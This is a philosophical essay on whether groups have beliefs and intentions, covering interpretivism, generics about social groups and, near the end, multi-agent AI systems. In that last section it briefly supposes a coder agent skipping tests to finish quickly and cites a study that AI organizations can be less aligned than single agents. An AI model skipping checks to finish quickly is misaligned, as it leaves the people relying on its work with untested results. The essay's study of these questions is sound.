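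*Interpreting Organizations* adds that an agent needs a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and can have authority and responsibility. Without this requirement, interpretivism would count even a river as an agent, since we could predict its course by saying that it wants to reach the sea. On this account, organisations have a rational point of view, unlike rivers.

A University of Leeds project on group attitudes, led by Robert Williams and funded by the European Research Council, developed a realist version of interpretivism. According to *GRoup thinking*, the EU's public record of the project on CORDIS, the project starts from the idea that to have a belief is for the correct interpretation to ascribe it to you. The correct interpretation is the one that makes you most responsive to reasons, given how you act and what evidence you have. The project applies the same definition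 to people and groups.

To avoid circularity when using this definition, we have to know what a group's actions and evidence are before we know what it believes. According to the project, what several members do counts as an action of the group when it is based on group preferences, which social psychologists study in research on how people identify with groups. This needn't be circular if individuals have these preferences when they think of themselves as members.

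The project's final report moves some way towards functionalism. According to CORDIS, the project concluded that realism about a group's thoughts is tenable only where the processes that produce them have a suitable causal structure. This is because believing or acting for a reason requires more than behaviour that happens to fit that reason. If three departments of a company independently stop buying from the same supplier, one because of the price, one because of a quarrel and one by mistake, the company may look as if it has decided that the supplier is unreliable, but that belief played no part in what happened.

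Another difficulty concerns coinciding groups, which have the same members. Strohmaier (2020) argues that functionalists can solve this problem but interpretivists can't. We can see why interpretivists might struggle if the same five people make up both a village's parish council and the board of its football club. Before we can interpret what the council does, we have to know which of their actions are the council's. We can learn this from its minutes and procedures, but they are part of the internal organisation that interpretivists hoped to do without.

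We also can't settle the matter by asking the group. Flanagan (2018) points out that a person can tell us what they intend, even if we don't know what produced the intention. A group can't give such first-person testimony, so Flanagan thinks we can identify its intentions only through whatever determines them. An interpretivist could reply that a group's conduct is also evidence of its intentions, but conduct often fits several interpretations, as the next example shows.

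### The university that underpays women

Pettigrew imagines a university in which nobody believes that women's labour is worth less than men's. But given its pay structures, promotion procedures and working environment, the best interpretation of its conduct is that the university itself believes this. There may be no report, policy or committee decision that plays the role of this belief, so a functionalist would probably say that the university doesn't have it, while an interpretivist would say that it does.

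The example is meant to illustrate a lesson from the study of institutional racism, that an organisation can act as if it were prejudiced when its members aren't. Under interpretivism, we can say so directly, and the university can't defend itself by pointing out that all its staff have good intentions.

But the belief may not be the best explanation. Suppose the university offers new staff 10% more than they earned in their last job. It hires a woman who earned $40,000 and an equally qualified man who earned $46,000, so she gets $44,000 and he gets $50,600. The rule widens the gap from $6,000 to $6,600, but it doesn't mention women or the value of anyone's work. Other beliefs would also fit these salaries. For example, the university might believe that women will accept lower offers, or that previous pay is a good measure of ability.

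We can choose between these interpretations by looking at what the university does in other situations. If it raises women's pay after learning of the gap, it isn't acting as we would expect if it believed women's work is worth less. If it keeps the gap after an audit and also gives less credit for women's research and teaching, it becomes much more plausible that it has that belief. A pay gap alone is therefore weak evidence of what a university believes. The gap is still a reason to change the pay rule, because the women are underpaid whatever the university believes.

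### Do group beliefs explain anything?

Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, argues that we should believe in a group's mental states only if they help explain what happens. One of his examples is the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". Suppose we use this intention to explain why Sally received a job offer from Microsoft, has a key to an office there and gets paid by the company. People in human resources talked to each other, each member of a hiring committee decided to vote for her, and someone sent the letter. An intention of Microsoft's adds nothing to this explanation.

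An obvious reply is that this reasoning would also eliminate the beliefs of individuals. Sally's neurons may in principle explain everything she does, so by the same standard her beliefs would add nothing to the explanation.

Rupert answers that the cases differ in two ways. First, each of us has good evidence from our own case that people have beliefs, but nobody has such evidence about companies. Second, replacing Sally's beliefs with neurons would take us out of psychology and into a science that can't express the patterns psychology describes. Replacing Microsoft's intention with its employees' intentions keeps us within psychology and only removes a duplicate, since we shouldn't count the company's intention in addition to theirs.

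A defender of group agents can look for patterns that descriptions of the individuals leave out. Suppose new people gradually replace everyone working on the operating system. If we know that Microsoft still intends to develop it, we can predict that the company will keep hiring programmers, whoever is in human resources at the time. We couldn't predict this from a list of what particular employees thought when they hired Sally.

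Rupert can reply that the new employees learn about the plan from documents and colleagues, and that their beliefs about it explain what they do. This seems right for each event. But we usually don't know all those beliefs, so talk of the company's intention can be the only practical way to make a prediction. Rupert doesn't deny that such talk is useful, or even that the sentence about Microsoft is true. He compares the sentence with "the average American family consists of 3.14 persons", which can be true although no family has 3.14 members. On this view, facts about Microsoft's employees and the things they use make the sentence about Microsoft true.

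The comparison is imperfect because employees consult the company's plan, and often follow it when they would have preferred another, whereas families don't consult the average when they decide how many children to have. Rupert could still explain the plan's role by what each employee believes about it. His argument is therefore strongest against anyone who treats a company's intention as a further cause beyond everything its employees think and do. He claims only that defenders of group mental states haven't yet shown that we need them, not that he has ruled such states out for good.

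### Is group agency a useful fiction?

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three ways of treating group agents as less than real, all of which Moen (2023) defends in *Groups as fictional agents*. The first treats a statement about what a group believes as a metaphor for what its members believe, as Quinton did. The second holds that the agency really belongs to some person or people who act for the group. Thomas Hobbes held a similar view and thought that the voice of an assembly was the voice of its majority. The third treats group agents as a convenient theoretical device, as when scholars of international relations describe a country as wanting to cut defence spending and believing that its rival will do the same.

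Pettit answers the first two with the discursive dilemma. If a group has to be consistent, it can't always adopt what most of its members believe, so its views can't just be the majority's views. (This argument doesn't apply if a dictator makes all the decisions.) Against the third, Pettit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that anything we can successfully interpret as an agent is one. On this view, if treating a company as an agent reliably works, its agency is real.

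Moen accepts that majorities can be inconsistent but denies that the group then takes control of its own views. The members know the procedure and can vote strategically. In the contract case, if the judges vote sincerely, they find the defendant liable when they vote on the premises but not when they vote on the verdict. But Judges 2 and 3, who each accept only one premise, may care most about the verdict or about getting the court to accept the premise they believe.

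| What Judges 2 and 3 care about most | Result of voting on the premises | Result of voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both care about their premise | Liable | Liable |
| Both care about the verdict | Not liable | Not liable |
| Judge 2 cares about the premise, Judge 3 about the verdict | Not liable | Liable |

The first two rows follow Moen's analysis. When both judges care about the verdict, each votes against the premise they believe, so a vote on the premises does not find the defendant liable. When both care about their premise, they vote "liable" on the verdict, because that commits the court to both premises. In these rows, what the judges want determines the result, and the procedure makes no difference. Moen concludes that the members control the outcome and that we don't need a group mind to explain it.

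The third row shows that this doesn't hold in general. If the two judges care about different things, the procedure determines whether the defendant is liable, so their preferences alone can't explain the result. Moen can treat the procedure as part of the judges' surroundings, much as the rules of chess are part of the players', and still say that only the judges are agents. But the explanation then has to include how the group is organised, which is what List and Pettit think makes some groups agents.

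Inferring what members want from how they vote is also risky. A judge who votes sincerely on the premises may do so out of duty, or because they don't know how the others will vote, rather than because they care more about the premises than the verdict.

Another of Moen's examples is harder for Pettit. Suppose all three judges can see that the contract forbade the action, but two of them want to make sure the court doesn't find the defendant liable. Neither knows how the others will vote, so both vote that the contract didn't forbid it. The court then adopts a view that every judge knows is false. We can't understand why the court missed such plain evidence if we treat it as an agent, so we have to look at the judges.

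This shows that a group whose members often mislead it is a poor example of an agent, because its beliefs don't respond to evidence. It is less clear that it shows the same about groups in general. When a person sees things that aren't there, we may have to look at the brain to understand why, but that doesn't make the person's other beliefs fictional. Moen would answer that neurons don't have aims of their own, whereas members do. This difference makes such breakdowns much more likely in groups. So whether a group counts as an agent depends partly on whether its members have reasons to report honestly what they know.

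### Can there be belief without consciousness?

Overgaard and Salice (2019) raise a different objection in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*. The group mind hypothesis is that groups can have mental states over and above those of their members. Overgaard and Salice argue against people, such as Pettit and Tollefsen, who accept this hypothesis but don't claim that groups have conscious experiences.

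They argue that to believe something, you have to take it to be true, and that you take it to be true only if you are disposed to judge consciously that it is, at least when you are awake, thinking clearly and considering the question. A group that can't make conscious judgments would therefore have no beliefs.

They use a military commander to show that acting on a claim isn't enough to count as believing it. The commander doesn't know where the enemy is but has to move his troops, so he assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense on that assumption. He may act just as he would if he believed it, but he has no settled view. Having stored information that guides what you do isn't enough either. English speakers can tell that "many times have I told him" is grammatical and that "my phone is cheaper than the one have you" isn't, so their minds may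 well contain a rule about when the verb can come first. But most have no idea whether that rule is correct if you ask them, so they don't believe it, even though it guides their judgments.

Gilbert and Pilchman would reply that group belief may be a different kind of belief, with different requirements. Overgaard and Salice think this reply leads to a dilemma. If states that merely guide behaviour can be beliefs in a group, then the grammar rule should count as a belief in a person. If the rule doesn't count as one, we need a reason why similar states should count in a group, and the fact that groups aren't people isn't enough.

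Another reply is that groups may have access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and controlling action. A company has something like this when all its departments receive a report and use it in their plans. Phenomenal consciousness, by contrast, means that there is something it is like to be in a state, such as pain. Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything can have access consciousness without any phenomenal consciousness. They also think their argument concerns the phenomenal kind, since it is about whether a claim seems true to someone.

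The commander example may show less than it is meant to. If he only assumes that the enemy is on the hill, he will probably send scouts, keep some troops in reserve and abandon the assumption after one report to the contrary. If he believes it, he is less likely to do these things. Companies can differ in the same way. One may plan its budget on the assumption that oil will stay cheap but buy insurance in case it doesn't, while another with the same budget and the same attitude to risk buys none. It makes sense to say that only the second believes oil will stay cheap, and we don't need to suppose that either company is conscious.

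Overgaard and Salice could say that a commander might hide his doubts perfectly and never send a scout. But a hidden doubt is easier to imagine in a person than in a company. If two companies behaved alike in every possible situation, any remaining difference in what they took to be true would seem to be a difference between their members.

Their conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because they allow that groups might have states that work like beliefs without being beliefs. They also mention a recent argument that functional equivalents of emotions such as guilt are enough to make a collective a moral agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that our practice of holding organisations responsible seems to presuppose that they have intentional states. If belief-like states are enough for responsibility, a court can blame a tobacco company for what it knew without first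 deciding whether companies are conscious.

### What a corporate intention implies about members

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees intends to buy a rival. Three of its five directors voted for the purchase, twelve employees are working on it, and the company has told nobody else. The intention is real on List's definition, because it guides what the company does. But at most 17 people in the company know about it, and some of them don't want the purchase to happen.

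Different members can contribute to an intention in different ways, and List thinks that each needs to share, at most, a commitment to some part of the plan. One employee may estimate what the rival's factories are worth, while another thinks the purchase is a terrible idea but drafts the contract because it is part of the job. The company's intention therefore gives us no good reason to think that a given one of its 1,000 employees wants the purchase.

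We can still infer that some members have done something towards the purchase, or would when the time came, because otherwise the company wouldn't intend it. The intention is better evidence of what people do in their jobs than of what they want. We can also predict more from it about the company's lawyers than about its receptionists.

New Yorkers have no beliefs or intentions as a group, because they aren't organised as a group agent. No procedure turns their tastes in breakfast into a goal for the group, and nobody acts on such a goal in their name. The city government can have intentions, but it is a different group. New Yorkers do follow a procedure to elect a mayor, but one choice every few years is hardly enough to show that the voters have beliefs and goals as a group. According to CORDIS, the Leeds project also holds that even the support of a large majority of voters doesn't make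 something the will of the population. The group must have the right structure and show its supposed beliefs and desires in what it does over time.

A crowd can look purposeful even without this. Rupert describes research on foraging animals, such as great tits. If one place has 80% of the food and another has 20%, about 80% of the animals go to the first and 20% to the second. Each bird simply visits places about as often as it has found food there, and the flock as a whole looks as if it has solved the problem of sharing out the food. New Yorkers might spread out among bagel shops just as efficiently on a Sunday morning, and we could explain this by what each of them knows about the queues.

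## Should we stop saying that groups believe and want things?

A speaker who says that a group believes something may mean that most of its members believe it, that they have agreed to treat it as true, or that the group acts on it. Listeners often can't tell which. List asks speakers to make clear which kind of attitude they mean. Pettigrew proposes that we drop such statements wherever people are likely to misunderstand them.

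List's request can be easy to meet when we talk about markets. In the Iowa election market, people trade bets that pay $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. To someone who thinks the candidate has a 60% chance, the bet is worth 60 cents, so List interprets a price of 60 cents as the market's aggregate degree of belief. But "the market thinks she will win" could also mean that most traders think so, which may not be true. Well-informed people have more reason to trade, and some traders buy because they expect others to pay more later. "The bet on her costs 60 cents" is hardly any longer and doesn't imply that most traders think she will win.

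### How honest speakers can spread a false belief

Pettigrew imagines that most senior members of Bangladesh's government think Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just, but that most Bangladeshi citizens don't. A false belief can then spread in four steps:

1. A reporter learns what the senior officials think.
2. The reporter writes "Bangladesh believes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just", using the country's name for its government. On that reading, the sentence is true.
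3. A reader takes "Bangladesh" to mean the people of Bangladesh.
4. The reader trusts the reporter and concludes that most Bangladeshis think the invasion is just.

The reader is right to trust the reporter, who is honest and well informed, but still ends up with a false belief. The reader may then infer from it that a Bangladeshi neighbour probably approves of the invasion, even if only a quarter of Bangladeshis do.

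The same thing can happen to one person over time. Someone who learns what the officials think may later remember only the sentence about Bangladesh and draw a conclusion about the citizens from it.

Pettigrew compares this with "tonk", an invented word from the philosophy of logic that has two rules. We may infer "p tonk q" from any claim p, and we may infer q from "p tonk q". So we can go from "grass is green" to "grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from there to "the moon is made of cheese". An ambiguous sentence can work the same way if people accept it because of one claim and then infer a different one from it. A generic can too, if people accept it when few members have a property and then infer that most do.

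Most ambiguity is harmless. The "bank" in "Bob went to a bank on Tuesday" could mean a riverbank, but listeners nearly always know what the speaker means. People may confuse the different meanings of "fake news", but some philosophers argue that these meanings are so similar that the mistakes are small. Pettigrew therefore has to show that people are likely to misunderstand claims about what groups believe, and that these misunderstandings leave them with beliefs that are far from the truth.

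The example shows that the mistakes can be large, since the officials and the citizens disagree. Pettigrew thinks mistakes are also likely, because readers need background knowledge to work out whom "Bangladesh" stands for, and many readers in Europe or the US lack it and rely on what they already believe. A reader who suspects that Bangladeshis are militaristic is more likely to think the sentence is about the citizens, and will then treat it as further evidence for that suspicion when reading the next such sentence.

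Readers can also make this mistake about a country they know well. "The UK believes it should increase taxes on higher earners" might be true of the public but false of the government. A voter who thinks the sentence is about the government might vote to re-elect it for a policy it doesn't have.

Pettigrew offers no experiments on how often people make these mistakes. Pettigrew infers that speakers don't notice the ambiguity from the fact that nearly all philosophers who write about group belief give it a single meaning, but this is weak evidence about newspaper readers. A better test would be to show people the sentence about Bangladesh and ask what share of its citizens approve of the invasion. If most people said they couldn't tell, the problem would be smaller than Pettigrew thinks.

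### Who speaks for a community?

"The LGBT+ community believes that marriage equality is a priority" can cause a different misunderstanding. Even if the speaker means only that most LGBT+ people in some place think so, and this is true, the word "community" may suggest an organised body, so a listener may take the sentence to report an official position.

Organised bodies usually have people who announce their views, so a listener who thinks a group is an organised body may look for its spokespeople. Pettigrew points out that some people will always be happy to be mistaken for them. This may do no harm when the question is marriage equality, since these people would probably say what most LGBT+ people think. But the listener may go on trusting them about other questions, on which they have no authority to speak for anyone else.

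Pettigrew develops this point from Adolph Reed Jr., who objected in the 1990s to talk of "the Black community". Reed asked who the community was and how we could assess the claims of people who said they represented it. A listener who wonders how these people know what everyone thinks may conclude that everyone must think alike. So a true summary of opinion on one question can lead listeners to believe falsely that the group agrees about most things.

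Besides changing the wording, people can change how the group is organised. Reed wanted Black people to organise more from the bottom up, which would have created procedures for making decisions. A spokesperson chosen through such a procedure could have real authority to speak for the people who took part.

According to Townsend's *Groups with minds of their own making*, analytic philosophers used to dismiss the idea of group agents partly because of another political worry, that it could encourage totalitarianism. Pettigrew, by contrast, allows that groups have beliefs, in several senses, and objects only to statements that leave the sense unclear.

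### Should we avoid generics about social groups?

Some philosophers make a similar case against generics about races, religions and sexes. The main example in Wodak and Leslie's *The Mark of the Plural* is a white father whose family's Black maid doesn't come to work one morning. He doesn't consider that she might be ill, and tells his children that Black people are unreliable. Wodak and Leslie argue that the children learn from his remark that Black people share a nature that makes them unreliable, and that this nature explains the maid's absence.

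In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, Haslanger (2010) denies that women are more submissive than men, even if the facts seem to support the claim. Suppose women in some society do defer to men more often, because people punish them when they don't. On Haslanger's view, "women are submissive" would still be misleading, because it suggests that women defer by nature and not because of how others treat them.

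Leslie's *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) links prejudice to our readiness to accept generics that ascribe a dangerous property to a kind even when few of its members have it. After a single terrorist attack, for example, some people may accept "Muslims are terrorists". Leslie suggests that if adults used fewer generics and labels for racial, ethnic and religious groups, children might be less likely to grow up thinking that each group's members share a hidden nature.

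*Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, describes an experiment that provides some of the evidence for this. Children and adults read a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Some read generics such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", and others read sentences such as "this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees". Those who read the generics were more inclined to treat Zarpies as having an inborn nature, for example by expecting an adopted Zarpie to take after its biological mother.

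Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, objects that such experiments compare a claim about many people with a claim about one, and that "Most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" might have the same effect as the generic. When Hoicka and others tested this in the work mentioned earlier, both kinds of sentence led people to expect that a new Zarpie would sleep in tall trees, but neither made them more likely to think that a Zarpie child raised elsewhere would. Neufeld and colleagues also report a study in which generics led people to infer a hidden nature only when the sentences described biological traits, as in "men grow beards". So the grammatical form alone doesn't seem to produce the belief.

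Saul also argues that the harmful belief often comes before the generic sentence that expresses it. If one attack is enough to make people generalise about Muslims, they will do so whether or not anyone uses a generic. One of Leslie's own examples supports this. Many English explorers reported only particular incidents in Africa, but their readers still formed sweeping beliefs about Africans.

Adding a quantifier doesn't always remove the harmful suggestion either. A shopkeeper once told Saul that many Asian men are abusive to women. Many men in any ethnic group are, but mentioning that the men are Asian suggests that their ethnicity has something to do with the abuse.

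Saul is probably right that generics aren't the main source of prejudice, but they can still spread it to people who haven't seen any evidence. If someone tells us "people from that town are thieves" because three of them robbed a shop, we can't tell how weak the evidence is, as we could if we had just been told about the robbery. This is a reason to state the evidence, whether or not generics make people believe in hidden natures.

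Avoiding generics altogether would also rule out some useful sentences. Saul points out that we need sentences like "Muslims are profiled by airport security" to describe injustice, and "boys like pink too" to correct what children hear elsewhere. But the worry that even harmless generics can mislead children applies to these sentences too, and Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2026) extend it to "girls are great at math" in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*.

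Mentioning the cause can reduce that risk. In experiments by Vasilyeva and others, adults and five- and six-year-old children readily explained a difference between groups by the groups' circumstances when cues pointed to those circumstances. Without such cues, most people explained the difference by something about the groups' members. "Girls play with dolls because toy shops put dolls in the girls' section" is still a generic, but it directs attention to the shops.

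Both sides also recognize the problem that people shift between readings of a generic. Saul describes someone who accepts that racists dislike Black people, then says that having one Black friend proves they aren't racist. That person is now reading "racists dislike Black people" to mean that racists dislike every Black person. Wodak and Leslie describe how a speaker who calls a group lazy can respond to counterexamples by saying that its members only tend to be lazy.

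Both sides also recommend questioning people who make such claims. We can ask how many members of the group they mean, how the group compares with others, and what explains the difference. Wodak and Leslie approve of using quantifiers but don't think this is enough, partly because listeners may remember sentences with "many" or "all" as generics. They also admit that the maid could hardly question her employer.

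The remaining disagreement is mainly about how far to avoid generics in our own speech. Saul says that Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, don't object to "doctors wear scrubs". Generics shift between readings, which is a stronger reason for care than their disputed effect on beliefs about hidden natures. Pettigrew gives a similar reason for avoiding unclear claims about what groups believe.

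### What would we lose?

We can sometimes make a claim about a group clearer by adding just one word, as when we replace "Bangladesh" with "Bangladesh's government". Other claims need much longer replacements. In Pettigrew's example of the safety testers, "the testers believe the batch is safe" would become something like "for each of the 100 tests, 99 of the 100 testers believe that the batch passed it".

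Pettigrew replies that we lose nothing by giving up a short sentence if listeners don't understand it as we intend. This is true when we are talking to strangers, but two testers who know the factory's procedure can use the short version safely. Pettigrew allows for this by proposing that we either spell out the meaning or give enough background to make it clear. In practice, Pettigrew's proposal differs little from List's.

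Experiments described by Neufeld and colleagues suggest that speakers can choose their words with listeners' conclusions in mind. Cooperative speakers tended to choose the generalisation that would lead listeners to infer roughly the right percentage. When speakers stood to gain from misleading listeners, they chose wording that widened the gap between the real percentage and the one listeners would infer. We should therefore be most careful with vague claims about groups when the speaker has an interest in how we understand them.

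A more serious problem concerns responsibility. Hyska notes in *On group lies and lying to oneself* that a group that can't have beliefs can't lie, so we could never hold it responsible for lying. Pettigrew doesn't deny that groups have beliefs, but if we stopped mentioning those beliefs, it might be harder to accuse a company of dishonesty.

We can often reword the accusation. In the tobacco example, instead of "Philip Morris lied", we could say that the company told the public smoking was safe when its directors knew it causes cancer. This version is easier to check and doesn't depend on any theory of group belief.

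It also makes it harder to shift the blame. Volkswagen blamed its cheating on emissions tests on "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted responsibility as a company but denied that any of its employees deserved blame. To judge either response, we need to find out who knew about the problem, who made the decisions and which procedures failed.

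But a list of what individuals knew may not be enough. In a case Hyska invents, a drug company's spokesperson says that its opioid pills are safe even when crushed. The directors know from confidential tests that the pills aren't safe when crushed, but they don't hear about her statement until later. An executive has deliberately kept her and the directors uninformed, so that nobody can say the company intended to deceive the public. If we mention only the executive, we leave out the company's part in the deception. We can hold the company responsible without saying what it believed, by saying that it gave the public false information about a danger its own tests had revealed.

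A court may still have to decide what a company knew or intended. It can define those words for the case, which makes misunderstanding less likely, so Pettigrew's proposal gives little reason to avoid them there.

### Three sentences rewritten

The first clearer version below uses the figures for the thousand New Yorkers. The details in the other two are invented.

| Original | Clearer version | Whom it covers | What makes it true | What it leaves open |
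|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorkers like bagels. | Of these 1,000 New Yorkers, 62% like bagels, compared with 48% of people elsewhere. | The thousand New Yorkers, and the people elsewhere | The two percentages | Whether Maria likes bagels, and why the percentages differ |
| The LGBT+ community believes that marriage equality is a priority. | Of the 2,000 LGBT+ adults who answered a city survey, 70% said that marriage equality was a priority. | The people who answered | At least 1,400 of them gave that answer | What other LGBT+ people think, and who, if anyone, may speak for them |
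| The company wants a merger. | The company's board voted by three to two to seek a merger, and its managers have started negotiations. | The company, acting through its board and managers | A majority vote of the five directors, and what the managers did next | What the employees think, and why each director voted as they did |

The first rewrite includes the figure for people elsewhere because readers who saw only the 62% might infer that living in New York is connected to liking bagels. If the figure elsewhere were also 62%, there would be little reason to mention New York. This rewrite can't replace the original if the speaker meant that liking bagels is part of being a real New Yorker.

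The second rewrite makes no claim about the whole community, because the people who answered the survey may not be typical of LGBT+ adults in the city. If the survey used a random sample and most of the people sampled replied, we could say that roughly 70% of LGBT+ adults in the city hold this view.

To write the third, we have to know how the company made its decision. A journalist who has heard only from an anonymous employee that "the company wants a merger" doesn't know whether the board has voted or the chief executive has merely mentioned the idea. The journalist should find out or tell readers that this is unclear.

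## What does it mean to say that a system of many AI agents has intentions or values?

Many AI systems consist of several agents that work together. Each agent is usually a language model (a program trained to produce text) with instructions for a particular role and access to files and other tools. Shen, Zhu and colleagues built a software team of this kind for *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). A project manager agent divides a job into tasks, and coding agents write the code and ask each other to approve it.

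Suppose a team of AI agents has one planner, one coder and one reviewer, and someone who has used it for a week says "it wants to finish quickly". For a single agent, we can take "wants" to mean that the agent usually chooses something when it has the choice, without deciding whether it has anything like a human desire.

### Three readings of "it wants to finish quickly"

Suppose we offer each agent the same choice 100 times, each time in a new conversation. It can deliver the software today with two failed tests, or tomorrow with none. The planner chooses today 80 times, the coder 70 times and the reviewer 10 times.

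| Reading | What the sentence claims | Evidence it needs | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The agents' separate preferences, combined by some rule, favour speed | Each agent's answers, and the rule | True by majority, false if the rule requires unanimity |
| Common | Every agent prefers speed, believes the others do, and so on | Each agent's answers, and its predictions about the others | False, because the reviewer prefers to wait |
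| Corporate | The system as a whole acts so as to finish quickly | What the system does when we change its circumstances | The answers don't settle it |

The aggregate reading can be true when the corporate one is false. If the reviewer rejects nearly everything and the coder starts again each time, the system will be slow even though two of its three agents prefer speed.

A common attitude would be hard to establish even if all three agents preferred speed, because agents often know little about each other. The coders in Shen and colleagues' team communicate with each other only by requesting and giving approval, so a coder might learn that a colleague accepts untested code but not learn why.

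To test the corporate reading, we could make the reviewer slower. A system that aims to finish quickly should make up the time elsewhere, for example by having the planner give the coder smaller tasks that the reviewer can check in parallel. We could also make the tests instant. If the coder still skips them, it isn't skipping them to save time.

### When do several agents act as one?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise this kind of test mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like interpretivists, they ascribe goals to a group when doing so predicts its behaviour.

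They compare two models of the same system. The detailed model includes every agent, and the simple model replaces some or all of them with a single agent that has one goal. One translation converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and another does the same for interventions, which are changes that we make to part of the system. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention that the translation covers,

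the translated outcomes of the detailed model after the intervention = the outcomes of the simple model after the translated intervention.

The two sides must also match when we don't intervene. But that isn't enough, because a team that always takes two days fits both "it wants to finish quickly" and "it works at a fixed pace". We can distinguish these descriptions by changing the deadline.

In most of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, an agent with a certain goal is something that always gives a best response, meaning that it acts in the way that best serves that goal however we change the rest of the system. This definition would make everything an agent, because even a brick does as well as possible by a goal that values all outcomes equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it responds differently to the same observations under at least two settings of the rest of the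 system.

### A reward that neither part pursues

The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims for the reward itself.

Suppose the actor chooses a route for a delivery robot. The robot arrives on time 30% of the time by route A and 60% of the time by route B. The system gets a reward with probability 0.9 if the robot is on time and 0.2 if it is late. The critic predicts

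- route A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- route B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

so the actor chooses B. If we then swap the rewards, so that arriving late is the better result, the predictions become 0.69 for A and 0.48 for B, and the actor switches to A.

A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the single-agent model is valid. That model also explains why the system as a whole has a reason to influence whether the robot is late, even though neither the actor nor the critic seems to have one. This is harder to see in the detailed model.

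The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. If the critic kept its old predictions after the swap, the actor would stay with route B, and the single-agent model would predict the wrong choice.

### When a group can't be an agent

The paper also gives conditions that rule out collective agency. According to its Proposition 16, a group can't be a non-trivial agent in the simple model if

1. each of its parts follows a fixed rule, which stays the same when we change the rest of the system,
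2. the translation never merges different inputs to the group into one, and
3. every intervention in the simple model corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

The proof takes any two settings of the rest of the simple model. By the third condition, we can produce both in the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules in both settings, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. Since the translation never turns different inputs into the same one, the group also responds to the same inputs in the same way in the simple model. The group therefore never adapts, but a non-trivial agent must.

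The second condition matters because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. Suppose the reviewer rejects code exactly when it fails a test, and the share of the coder's submissions that fail rises from 10% to 40%. If the simple model records only that the coder submitted something, the reviewer seems to have become stricter, although its rule hasn't changed.

Whether the proposition's first condition holds for language models depends on how we describe them. Developers usually don't retrain a model while it is working, so we could say that its rule is fixed and only its inputs change. But if its instructions describe what counts as success, we could instead treat new instructions as a change in the rest of the system, to which the agent adapts.

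Two agents can share a goal without acting as a single agent. Suppose the planner and the coder each choose between an old tool and a new one. The team scores 2 if both choose the new tool, 1 if both choose the old one and 0 if they choose differently. Both want the highest score. If both are using the old tool, neither can do better by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent that controlled both choices would pick the new tool for both, so treating the team as a single agent gives the wrong prediction when they are stuck.

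The result changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the new tool, and the pair acts as one agent. So whether a group is an agent in this sense can depend on how its members reason about each other, even when their goals are the same.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Real groups will rarely fit a single-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close the fit was in a simulation. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen's benefit is

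a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary between citizens. The first term is what the citizen gains from pollution, such as cheaper goods. The other two make further pollution less attractive, and the last depends on what every country does.

The interventions lower the value that citizens place on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a benefit formula of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention.

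| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total benefit. That total has the same form as the country's benefit formula, so the single-agent model fits this rule by construction. The small remaining error comes from training.

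The model can fit almost any result, so its low error under the median rule is less informative than it looks, even though nothing in that rule guarantees a good fit. If a country's sensitivity to total pollution is δ, any pollution level q results from a goal in which the ratio of the first two coefficients is 2(q + δQ). So for any levels the votes produce, some set of goals for the five countries yields exactly those levels. The network also receives every citizen's preferences before it sets any country's goal. The low error therefore shows that the outcome depends on the citizens' preferences in a way that a network can learn. The result would be better evidence of agency if each country's goal could depend only on its own citizens' preferences and the model still predicted how the country responds to the others.

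The random dictator result is also harder to interpret than it looks. Under this rule, each country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences, so it behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's goal. The model fails because the network has to make its prediction without information about which citizen the country picked.

### What a behavioural test leaves out

Different goals can fit the same behaviour. If computing time costs money, a team that wants to finish quickly and one that wants to save money may do the same things. We could offer the team a faster computer at a higher price to find out which goal better predicts its behaviour. But however many interventions we try, some different goals will still predict the same behaviour in all of them.

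The observer also chooses which interventions to try and how to translate them. On Dennett's view, successful interpretation is enough for agency. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. The mathematical version is less open to that objection, since two people who agree on the models, the interventions and the translation can't disagree about whether the two sides match. They may still disagree about whether a given translation is reasonable.

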